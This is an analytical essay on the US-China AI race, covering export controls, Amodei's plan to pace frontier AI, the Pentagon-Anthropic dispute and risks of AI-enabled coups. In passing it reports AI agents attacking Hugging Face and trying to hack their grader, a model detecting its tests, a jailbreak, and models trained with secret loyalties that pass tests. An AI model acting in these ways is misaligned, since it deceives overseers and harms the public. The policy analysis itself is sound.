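Even a constant lag can mean a large difference in capability if AI improves quickly. If the length of the longest task a model can complete doubled every four months, a 4-month lead would multiply that length by 2, an 8-month lead by 4, a 12-month lead by 8, and a 24-month lead by 64. When a Chinese model could complete a one-hour task, an American model 12 months ahead could complete an eight-hour task, and one 24 months ahead could complete a 64-hour task, which is more than a week and a half of full-time work.

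Fast progress lengthens the lag only if the leader moves faster than the follower. If both countries' models double in capability every four months, a country that is 12 months behind now will still be 12 months behind in 2030, and the leader will still have an eightfold advantage.

In Anthropic's good scenario, Chinese companies match the American models of 2028 only in 2029 or 2030. If they were seven months behind in May 2026, they would have to cover 31 months of American progress to match the American models of May 2028. That would take them until May 2029 at 86% of the American pace, or until May 2030 at 65%.

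A 12-month lead therefore needs only a modest difference in speed, which tighter controls might produce even without recursive self-improvement. A 24-month lead is much harder to reach, because Chinese developers would have to move a third more slowly than American developers for four years. Since 2023 the lag has varied between 4 and 14 months, and it has not grown steadily even though controls were in force throughout.

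Anthropic suggests that the leader might speed up because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments, and so find more ways to improve their models. Recursive self-improvement would then make this search faster. In Anthropic's words, a compute advantage "compounds into algorithmic advantage", and then into a durable lead.

If this loop were already strong, the lag should be growing, but there was little sign of that until the middle of 2026. AISI saw the gap in hacking narrow, and Epoch AI put the average lag of open models on its index at four months, compared with three in an earlier estimate. Evidence from the last few months fits Anthropic's theory somewhat better. AISI called the jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April some of the largest it had seen, Kimi K3 did not match them in July, and by November Tom's Hardware expected Chinese models to fall further behind. But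 losing access to chips and American models would also set Chinese developers back, so a wider lag would not show that AI was speeding up its own development. The outside assessments that Puel described in November concluded only that a drastic acceleration could not be ruled out.

A better American model may speed up AI research on both sides, because Chinese laboratories, according to Anthropic, use American models as research tools. Since September 2025, Anthropic has tried to prevent such use by refusing to serve companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they are. If American laboratories keep their best research tools to themselves, their progress should speed up more than that of Chinese laboratories.

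### Whether controls help China in the long run

Critics argue that export controls push China to build the chip industry that America wants to prevent. Kyle Chan told a House committee that China was trying to localise nearly every major part of the semiconductor supply chain in the face of the controls. Forkast cites a Bernstein Research projection that domestic chips will supply 55% of the Chinese market in 2027, up from 17% in 2023, and that domestic capacity will exceed demand by 2028. DeepSeek is also rewriting its software to run on Huawei's chips, which would make them more useful to other users in China.

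Anthropic replies that Beijing had already decided to become self-sufficient. Its Made in China 2025 programme and national chip fund began years before the export controls. China still cannot buy the most advanced Dutch machines for printing chips, and cannot make enough high-bandwidth memory. Anthropic also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency.

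The reply shows that the controls did not start China's effort, but they may still have strengthened it. Chinese companies have little reason to help Huawei fix its software while they can buy Nvidia chips, but they have to help if they can't. Market share is a poor measure of the result, though, because Huawei can win half of a market that the controls have made much smaller and still produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Bernstein's forecast of a surplus also conflicts with McGuire's view that demand in China is growing far faster than Huawei's output.

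The argument depends heavily on when powerful AI arrives. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Huawei's best hope of overcoming its weaker manufacturing is to stack layers of processing circuits, and it doesn't plan to sell an AI chip made this way before 2030. If powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, the controls will have worked in the years that matter most to Amodei. If it takes until the late 2030s, America may face a rival that has its own chips and no reason to heed a threat to withhold American ones.

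### From better models to power

Amodei wrote in September that even if Chinese projects avoided losing control of AI, a lead would let them dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that nobody has shown how a lead would produce that dominance. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and that it needs enough military strength to deter an attack, but he asks what a country would lead in, by how much and for how long.

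One country might have the best model for solving mathematical problems while another uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Bauschard thinks a lead matters only when it changes what one side can do to the other. His example is a system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could not detect or counter. A slightly higher leaderboard rank would not have that effect. Besides AI, drones need minerals, components, factories, energy, trained engineers and a way to reach the battlefield.

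He also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control but assuming that Chinese AI will obey the Chinese government. This criticism is less convincing, because Amodei says Chinese projects would run the same risk and then considers what would happen if they avoided it.

Anthropic provides the strongest support for Bauschard on manufacturing. Chhabra told the senators that China's manufacturing and defence industrial base was more than twice the size of America's, and that China could build ships at more than 200 times the American rate. He thought China might be far better placed to use powerful AI for military production. He warned that America could develop the best models first and "still lose the marathon for durable strategic advantage" if its companies and government adopted AI too slowly.

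Wider adoption can outweigh a modest lead in quality. Suppose an American model saves each user eight hours of work a week and a Chinese model saves six. If a fifth of American workers and two-fifths of Chinese workers use their country's model, the average saving across all workers is 1.6 hours in America and 2.4 in China. Brookings describes China as running several races, including for efficiency and for AI in the physical world, while American companies spend far more on computing power. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, and Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years.

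China also has more spare electricity. Chhabra says that it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as America, and keeps at least twice the capacity it needs. American regional grids usually keep about 15% in reserve. Electricity cannot replace missing memory chips, but it lets China run less efficient processors in larger numbers. A sceptic quoted by the Lowy Institute expects China to do better once computing power stops being the main bottleneck, unless America builds more power plants and revives its factories.

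The best reply to Bauschard is that in software, a better model can be useful without new factories. Anthropic says Firefox's developers used Mythos Preview to fix more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. It also warns about what the CCP could have done with the same model. Bauschard accepts that this specific kind of gap is serious, and it could matter even if it lasted only four months.

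Weapons still take time to build, which gives a rival a chance to catch up. Chhabra proposes preparing American industry now so that it can "leapfrog" China's when powerful AI arrives. The military half of the entente strategy therefore depends on factories and power plants as well as on models and chips.

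## Whether a lead can buy time for safety

A lead of a few months may be too short to turn into new weapons, but it might let American companies slow down without falling behind China. In early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that he wanted a two-year lead partly to leave time for safety work. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress by Fist, Khan and colleagues, argues that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage AI's risks and more leverage in negotiations. Critics reply that companies use up any lead by racing one another. Amodei's call in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down tested both views.

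### What changed Amodei's mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei writes that calls to slow AI made little sense to him in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of that period could barely act in the world or deceive anyone, and he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how training goes right and wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure if a slowdown gave them another year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability.

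Two developments persuaded him that the extra time was urgent as well as useful. One is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, he writes, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He fears that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results, and says companies should pursue it very carefully, "if at all".

The other was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He says milder incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

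The evidence for the attack is better than the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, documented what the agents did, whereas claims of acceleration rely heavily on companies' reports about themselves. Fist and colleagues see empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but think it less clear how much this will accelerate AI or create severe risks. Others shared Amodei's worry, however. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had called on the American government in July to build the capacity to control the pace of such research.

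### The three steps

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders should confirm they have done so. It does not mean that they should stop training models. He proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

Each frontier company would first admit embedded evaluators from an organisation such as METR, with ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would have desks, badges, company laptops and mostly the same permissions as the company's own risk assessment teams. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to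 this step immediately, without waiting for its competitors.

Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Rivals who agree to hold back their products may break competition law, so Amodei wants the government to grant an antitrust waiver, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a New Indian Express column by the public policy specialist Aditya Sinha. Because laws take time, Amodei thinks companies should start setting standards voluntarily.

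Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei describes four levels of agreement:

1. a ban on using AI to help make biological weapons
2. tests of powerful models before release, covering hacking, biology and alignment
3. a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the Cold War
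4. a full pause, which he thinks unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify

### The lead as a budget

Under the plan, as Bauschard summarises it, democracies can slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei therefore wants to keep export controls and add measures against chip smuggling, remote access to foreign datacenters, theft of models and unauthorised distillation. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) quotes his claim that these measures, done well, would widen America's lead significantly over "the next 3-5 years".

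This means the lead limits how long American companies can delay in total before China catches up. Suppose America is seven months ahead and China keeps to its present speed. American companies could stop for seven months or work at half speed for 14, and in either case China would draw level at the end. Both options delay progress by seven months, well short of the "year or two" that Amodei would like.

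Chip controls could lengthen the American lead and so allow more time for safety work. If they held China to 80% of the American pace, the lead would grow by about 2.4 months a year, reaching 12 months after roughly two years and 19 months after five. But Amodei thinks a catastrophic swarm could be possible within 6 to 12 months, by which time the controls would have added two or three months at most. If he is right, most of the extra time would come too late to help prepare for that danger.

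The lead may allow more time than this, since Chinese developers who learn partly from American models might also slow down if new ones stopped appearing. Some precautions also don't require going slower. Fist and colleagues would have the government set thresholds for dangerous automation of AI research and encourage any company that crossed one to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or into spreading existing AI. They say they are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks.

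A harder problem is that no single company controls how the lead is used. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, explains that when a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. Even if every company agrees that a slowdown would be safer, none wants to go first. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company that stopped for seven months would fall behind its American rivals long before China caught up. Chip controls therefore provide time for safety only if American companies slow down together, and much of Amodei's argument depends on his second step.

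Sinha objects that Amodei asks America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. He draws on a mathematical model of a two-player race from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Tegmark heads. The model's variables are the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether there is any prize to win. In one of its four outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the other player sprints to overtake it.

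Sinha thinks Amodei assumes this outcome and tries to prevent it with export controls. But in the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, and a chip shortage doesn't increase that fear. If the model is right, telling Beijing what went wrong in American laboratories might do more to stop the sprint than another chip rule. Sinha complains that Amodei gives incident sharing one sentence and chips three paragraphs. Amodei could answer that a laggard with too few chips cannot sprint very far, whatever it fears. But a government that cannot overtake can still refuse to sign an agreement.

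### Responses in September

The heads of three rival companies responded warmly within two days, but their support was limited. Altman agreed on 12 September that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan, and Sinha noted that none of the three had named a rate of progress.

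President Trump rejected the idea. Within three days of the essay he had called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in Ireland. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that if China took the lead, nothing else would matter. On that view, America can't risk a pause that China does not join, however much it might improve safety. Amodei writes that he agrees with Bessent about the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead, but unlike the administration, he thinks America can give up some of its lead without losing it. His position is open to the objection that any slowdown helps China, because nobody knows exactly how large the lead is.

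David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, argued that the leading companies can slow down without permission and that the law already makes them pay for harmful products. Sinha replies that OpenAI's agents attacked outsiders, so losing dissatisfied customers would not have made the company pay for the harm. Liability also applies only after the damage is done, so it is little use against a catastrophe that no company could afford to compensate.

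Chinese critics accused Amodei of Cold War thinking. Alberto attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, though that attribution is uncertain. The state newspaper Global Times made a similar charge, describing the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from AI governance. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the newspaper that it was contradictory to call for cooperation with China while trying to slow it down.

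Global Times has an obvious interest in ending export controls, but others without that interest made a similar point. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to Singapore's Straits Times, argued that China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei has labelled it a grave danger. He suggested stressing what both sides stand to lose. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused Amodei of promoting the AI cold war he claims to oppose. Bauschard worries that a growing American lead could give Beijing a reason to act early, before it loses the chance.

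A different objection concerns who should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but says that all of his proposals happen to benefit Anthropic and that he was not worried enough to delay its stock market listing. Bank supervision works because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects embedded evaluators without that backing to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to check the energy company Enron. He also questions who would pay them, because an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the Anthropic employee at the next desk will eventually apply to join Anthropic, and one who earns the same will depend on Anthropic's investors.

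### A speed limit in law

Amodei conceded much of Karpf's case on 30 November in Part 2, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He proposes that a federal law contain at least five elements, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes:

- risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally
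- independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models
- embedded evaluators with access like an employee's
- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance further

The speed limit, the most novel part, would legally require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build a better one, and a qualified agency could extend it. Amodei thinks it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for a company to attempt full recursive self-improvement, in which people play no part in building the next model. He thinks today's models cannot do this but their successors might soon. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that quotes the essay at length, reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version for its own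 models, with an exemption for safety work.

The time a company loses to such a wait depends on how much faster the new model does research than the old one. If the new model is 1.5 times as fast, a company that uses the old one during a 90-day wait does work that the new one could have done in 60 days, so it loses a month. If the new model is three times as fast, the company loses two months. With two such models a year, it would lose four months a year, which would use up an eight-month lead in two years if China accepted no limit and controls added nothing. The speed limit would cause longer delays as self-improvement gets stronger, which is also when the limit would be most useful.

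Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises his answer to worries about China, which is that America has other ways to restrain it, including three bills on chips before Congress, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Zvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei admits, because Chinese companies that caught up might not push the frontier much further themselves. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further with a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

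Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, raised the opposite worry. He complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also complained that rules for frontier companies would let the incumbents shut others out. Rules that apply only to the most capable models would spare most start-ups, which weakens this complaint, but it would still matter to a company trying to reach the frontier for the first time.

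### What had changed by December

Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Zvi credits both Anthropic and OpenAI with letting evaluators in, but says neither has given them the full employee-like access it promised, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Sinha adds that bank examiners work for the regulator, whereas the AI company invites these evaluators and keeps a narrow power to redact. The writer SE Gyges, whom Karpf quotes, argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The evaluators can still discover things that outsiders would miss, but they can't make a company slow down.

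On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei sees these measures as similar to his first step. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, and its checks concern how a company runs itself, so they do not limit how fast it develops AI. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

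The third step has produced a channel for talks. After Xi's state visit to Washington, the American government announced on 25 September a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November. Amodei applauded the hotline. It could help stop a runaway swarm from causing an international crisis, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. Chris McGuire, who worked on arms control with Russia before he led American policy on AI and China, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* that a deal was "extremely unlikely today", but that Washington could make one more likely. IFP proposes using the dialogue to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways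 to verify compliance.

Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It is also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei says no incident prompted the training delay, and that it will last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied by January. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest American rival, the delay used up almost half of that lead. Against a Chinese rival six to 12 months behind, it used up between an eighth and a quarter.

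Google didn't follow, and released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. One of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company saw early signs of recursive self-improvement. OpenAI had paused its largest training run for a few weeks over the summer, after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. It still released Astra, although Rodriguez says that the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that outside testers had told OpenAI they could not judge whether it was safe.

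The events of these months support the critics more than Amodei. America's lead over China did not make its companies slow down together, and the company that slowed most lost ground to Google. The two pauses do show that companies can use a little of their lead for safety, but Anthropic paused voluntarily and OpenAI paused because its own model showed alarming abilities, so neither case is evidence that a larger national lead would produce more caution.

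### Which steps need a lead

| Part of the plan | Need for a lead over China | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | None, since they cost some secrecy but little time | In place at Anthropic, with less access than it promised |
| Common safety standards in democracies | Little, unless meeting them takes months | A voluntary accord |
| Limits on pace in democracies | Large, unless China accepts similar limits | No law, only Anthropic's own rule and delay |
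| Ban on AI help with biological weapons | None, since each country gains whoever is ahead | A hotline and a dialogue |
| Speed limit agreed with China | Some, as leverage, but verification matters more | Under discussion among experts |

A lead cannot replace verification. Sinha recalls that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. SALT limited missiles, which satellites could count. But a datacenter that is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering routine questions. In *ModelTalk*, a discussion published with Schneider and Sun, the researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that anyone can even measure the frontier. Amodei concedes that companies might get around limits on inputs such as computing power.

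Inspectors inside the laboratories could see much more, and the United States could hardly ask China to admit them if American companies had refused. Inspectors may therefore matter more to an agreement with China than chip controls do, although they are the part of the plan that doesn't require a lead.

The September plan moves the entente strategy towards negotiation. In 2024 Amodei wanted the last adversaries to stop competing and accept the coalition's terms. He now proposes agreements under which China would keep its own AI industry and both countries would limit what they build. This develops his remark to ChinaTalk that the world would eventually need international governance. The plan treats China as a second centre of power and requires its consent.

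But Amodei does not want the two centres to be equal. He would widen the American lead first and seek the more ambitious limits later, although SALT succeeded only when the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal. China might accept the ban on biological weapons whether it was ahead or behind, because a pandemic would harm it too. It would have much less reason to accept a speed limit that kept it permanently in second place, as Washington would be asking it to do on Amodei's timetable.

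## Who would control the AI: governments, companies or users

Pacing would change how fast companies build powerful AI, but someone would still have to decide who may use it and for what. Under the entente strategy, democratic governments and their suppliers would have the strongest systems. Altman and Zuckerberg want AI to reach everyone, though companies would still run most of it. Either arrangement could leave control with a few people. Two events in 2026 strained the entente arrangement: a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and a government order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models.

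### Amodei's limits on democracies

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that "would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He applies this rule to the four tools he fears dictators would use: surveillance, propaganda, autonomous weapons and strategic advice. He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, calling both entirely illegitimate.

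Amodei doubts that current American law is enough to stop mass surveillance by the government. The government could probably record every conversation on every street corner without violating the constitution. Until now, such recordings would have been nearly useless, because nobody could have listened to them all. AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. Amodei would support new civil liberties laws, and possibly a constitutional amendment, to prevent this.

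Amodei finds it harder to draw a line on weapons and strategic advice, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. His main fear is that there will be too few "fingers on the button". A general needs thousands of soldiers to cooperate to turn an army on the public, but a handful of people could command an army of drones by themselves. Amodei suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee such systems directly, but he doesn't say which branches or how.

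The rule is hard to apply because democracies and autocracies use many of the same tools. Police might use a drone to follow a suspected bomber with a judge's permission, and an identical drone to follow a journalist. It matters whether anyone can stop the police from following the journalist. Someone therefore needs the authority to decide when a government has broken the rule, but Amodei does not say who. A month after he published the essay, he was in a public dispute with the government over who had that authority.

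### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic says it was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the American government's classified networks. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, used Claude to analyse intelligence, plan operations and conduct cyber operations. According to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the contracts excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

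These differ from the two red lines in his essay. He has dropped propaganda and added autonomous weapons, which he had treated as a matter for great caution. He rejects domestic surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objects to autonomous weapons mainly on practical grounds. He thinks they may prove critical to national defence, but that today's models are too unreliable and the military lacks proper safeguards for such weapons.

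Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons would therefore lapse if the models and the oversight improved. His limit on surveillance would remain, but it applies only inside the United States. Because he supports lawful foreign intelligence work, the limit does little to protect citizens of allied countries.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on a later court opinion, describes how the dispute began. In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, directed his department to require that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use" of the technology. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept, and Amodei refused on the 26th. Amodei said the department had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to force it to remove its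 limits on Claude's use. He pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second as essential.

Fortune (2026) reported that Trump then ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and three days later his department ordered the company's products removed within 180 days.

The Pentagon argued that companies should not make military policy. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions, according to Common Dreams. This argument has some democratic force, since Americans elect their president and Congress but did not elect Amodei. If the law lets officials buy too much personal data, Congress can change it. Amodei replied that the law had not caught up with AI, which is also true. A company's contract is a poor substitute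 for a statute, but Congress had not passed one.

Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and may choose another supplier, and he offered to help with the switch. His limits were therefore closer to a condition of sale than to a veto. Hegseth's designation went well beyond choosing another supplier, because it could also stop other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

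Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), both law firm summaries, describe the results.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence statute about risks from an "adversary" | A 2018 procurement law about risks from "any person" |
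| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Winner | Anthropic | The government, by two votes to one |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Did Hegseth retaliate against Anthropic's public criticism? | Yes | No, he acted because contract talks had failed |

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the appeals court. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the AI refused to cooperate during an operation. The evidence about the possible military operation is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement in February that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations.

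The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer criticizes the ruling. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, but the judges thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory update it. The firm asks whether a logistics contractor would also be a supply chain risk if it refused to send its staff into a war zone without protection.

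Anthropic has asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

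On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms forbid developing weapons and managing battles. Those restrictions are much broader than the two exclusions Amodei described in February, so the two sides disagree even about what Anthropic refuses to do. The site also cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

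The dispute shows that a company's refusal is a weak safeguard, because a government that wants to watch its citizens needs only one willing supplier. Anthropic could publicise the issue and go to court, but it couldn't stop the department from doing the same thing with another company's model. Anthropic did accept a real loss to keep its limits, which makes its stated concern more credible.

### How a small group could seize power

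Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, develop the fear of too few fingers on the button in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Like Ball, they argue that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers have needed, and they describe three ways this could help people who want to seize power:

- **Open loyalty.** A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader personally.
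- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI developer trains a model to serve a hidden master. The model passes its tests, the army adopts it, and it acts when the moment comes. If it helps to build later models, it might pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government have much better AI for hacking, weapons design or strategy than anyone else.

The argument applies to long-established democracies, which have also relied on leaders needing other people's cooperation. The entente strategy could make all three routes easier, because it ties the strongest AI to the military and gives officials reasons for secrecy and speed. But a state without strong AI might fall to a foreign autocracy, which is Amodei's concern. The argument therefore supports building checks inside the leading country before it gains a large lead, though it does not show that the country should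 give up the lead.

The paper proposes several such checks. Developers would train their models to refuse to help with coups, and governments would require military AI to obey the law. Outside experts would look for secret loyalties in the models. Several independent bodies would share access to the most powerful capabilities, and the armed forces would buy AI from more than one supplier.

A soldier can refuse an unlawful order, and the authors want military AI to do the same. But in the Pentagon dispute, the appeals court accepted Claude's refusals as part of a reasonable case for excluding it. The refusals concerned research questions, and the case had nothing to do with coups, but the ruling still gives suppliers a reason to sell the military a model that never refuses. On the other hand, Hegseth's worry that a private company could shape the military's software is close to the authors'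 worry about secret loyalties. A government should want to know what its supplier has trained a model to do.

Limiting AI to "any lawful use" would also protect the public less as machines replace soldiers and officials, who have often been the ones to notice unlawful uses and object. If a handful of people gave the orders and software carried them out, someone else would need access to the records to notice unlawful uses.

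Buying from several suppliers reduces any one company's hold over the army, but it also lets a government reward the company that asks the fewest questions. A scenario that depends on robots replacing soldiers is some way off, because armies still consist mainly of people and no country has enough armed robots to replace them. Surveillance doesn't need robots, so that danger could arrive much sooner.

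### The June access order

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models that had been out for only a few days. These were Fable 5, which was for general use, and Mythos 5, the company's strongest model for cybersecurity. The order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called it unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

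According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the government had heard of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. In a demonstration of the technique, someone asked Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic is an interested party, but more than 120 security specialists also wrote to the Commerce Department to contest the order, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*.

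On 26 June the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). GovConWire reported that the change followed weeks of negotiation and that Anthropic made four commitments to work more closely with the government, including access to its models before release.

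Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide, but at first restored Mythos 5 only to selected American organisations. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company still had to coordinate with the government before restoring Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad.

Amodei had called that month for the government to have the power to block unsafe models. Anthropic said it still supported such a power if a law made the process transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical facts". In Anthropic's view, the June order met none of these conditions. Without such a law, an administration can act for mistaken or hidden reasons, and the company has to comply before it can dispute them.

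The order also weakened the promise to share AI's benefits with allies. About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries had been using Mythos 5 to look for flaws in critical infrastructure such as energy, water and health systems. Clubic names France, Germany, Italy, Japan, India, Australia and South Korea among those countries. All seven are democracies, and several are among America's closest allies, but the order treated their citizens the same as those of a hostile state.

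Leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), a group of rich democracies, met in France three days after the order. Their delegations discussed letting "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use the restricted models, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*. They reached no agreement at the summit, and the US government turned down at least one request for a bilateral exemption. French president Emmanuel Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Amodei urged the leaders not to let AI divide them, but the US order had just given other countries a reason to look for AI outside the US.

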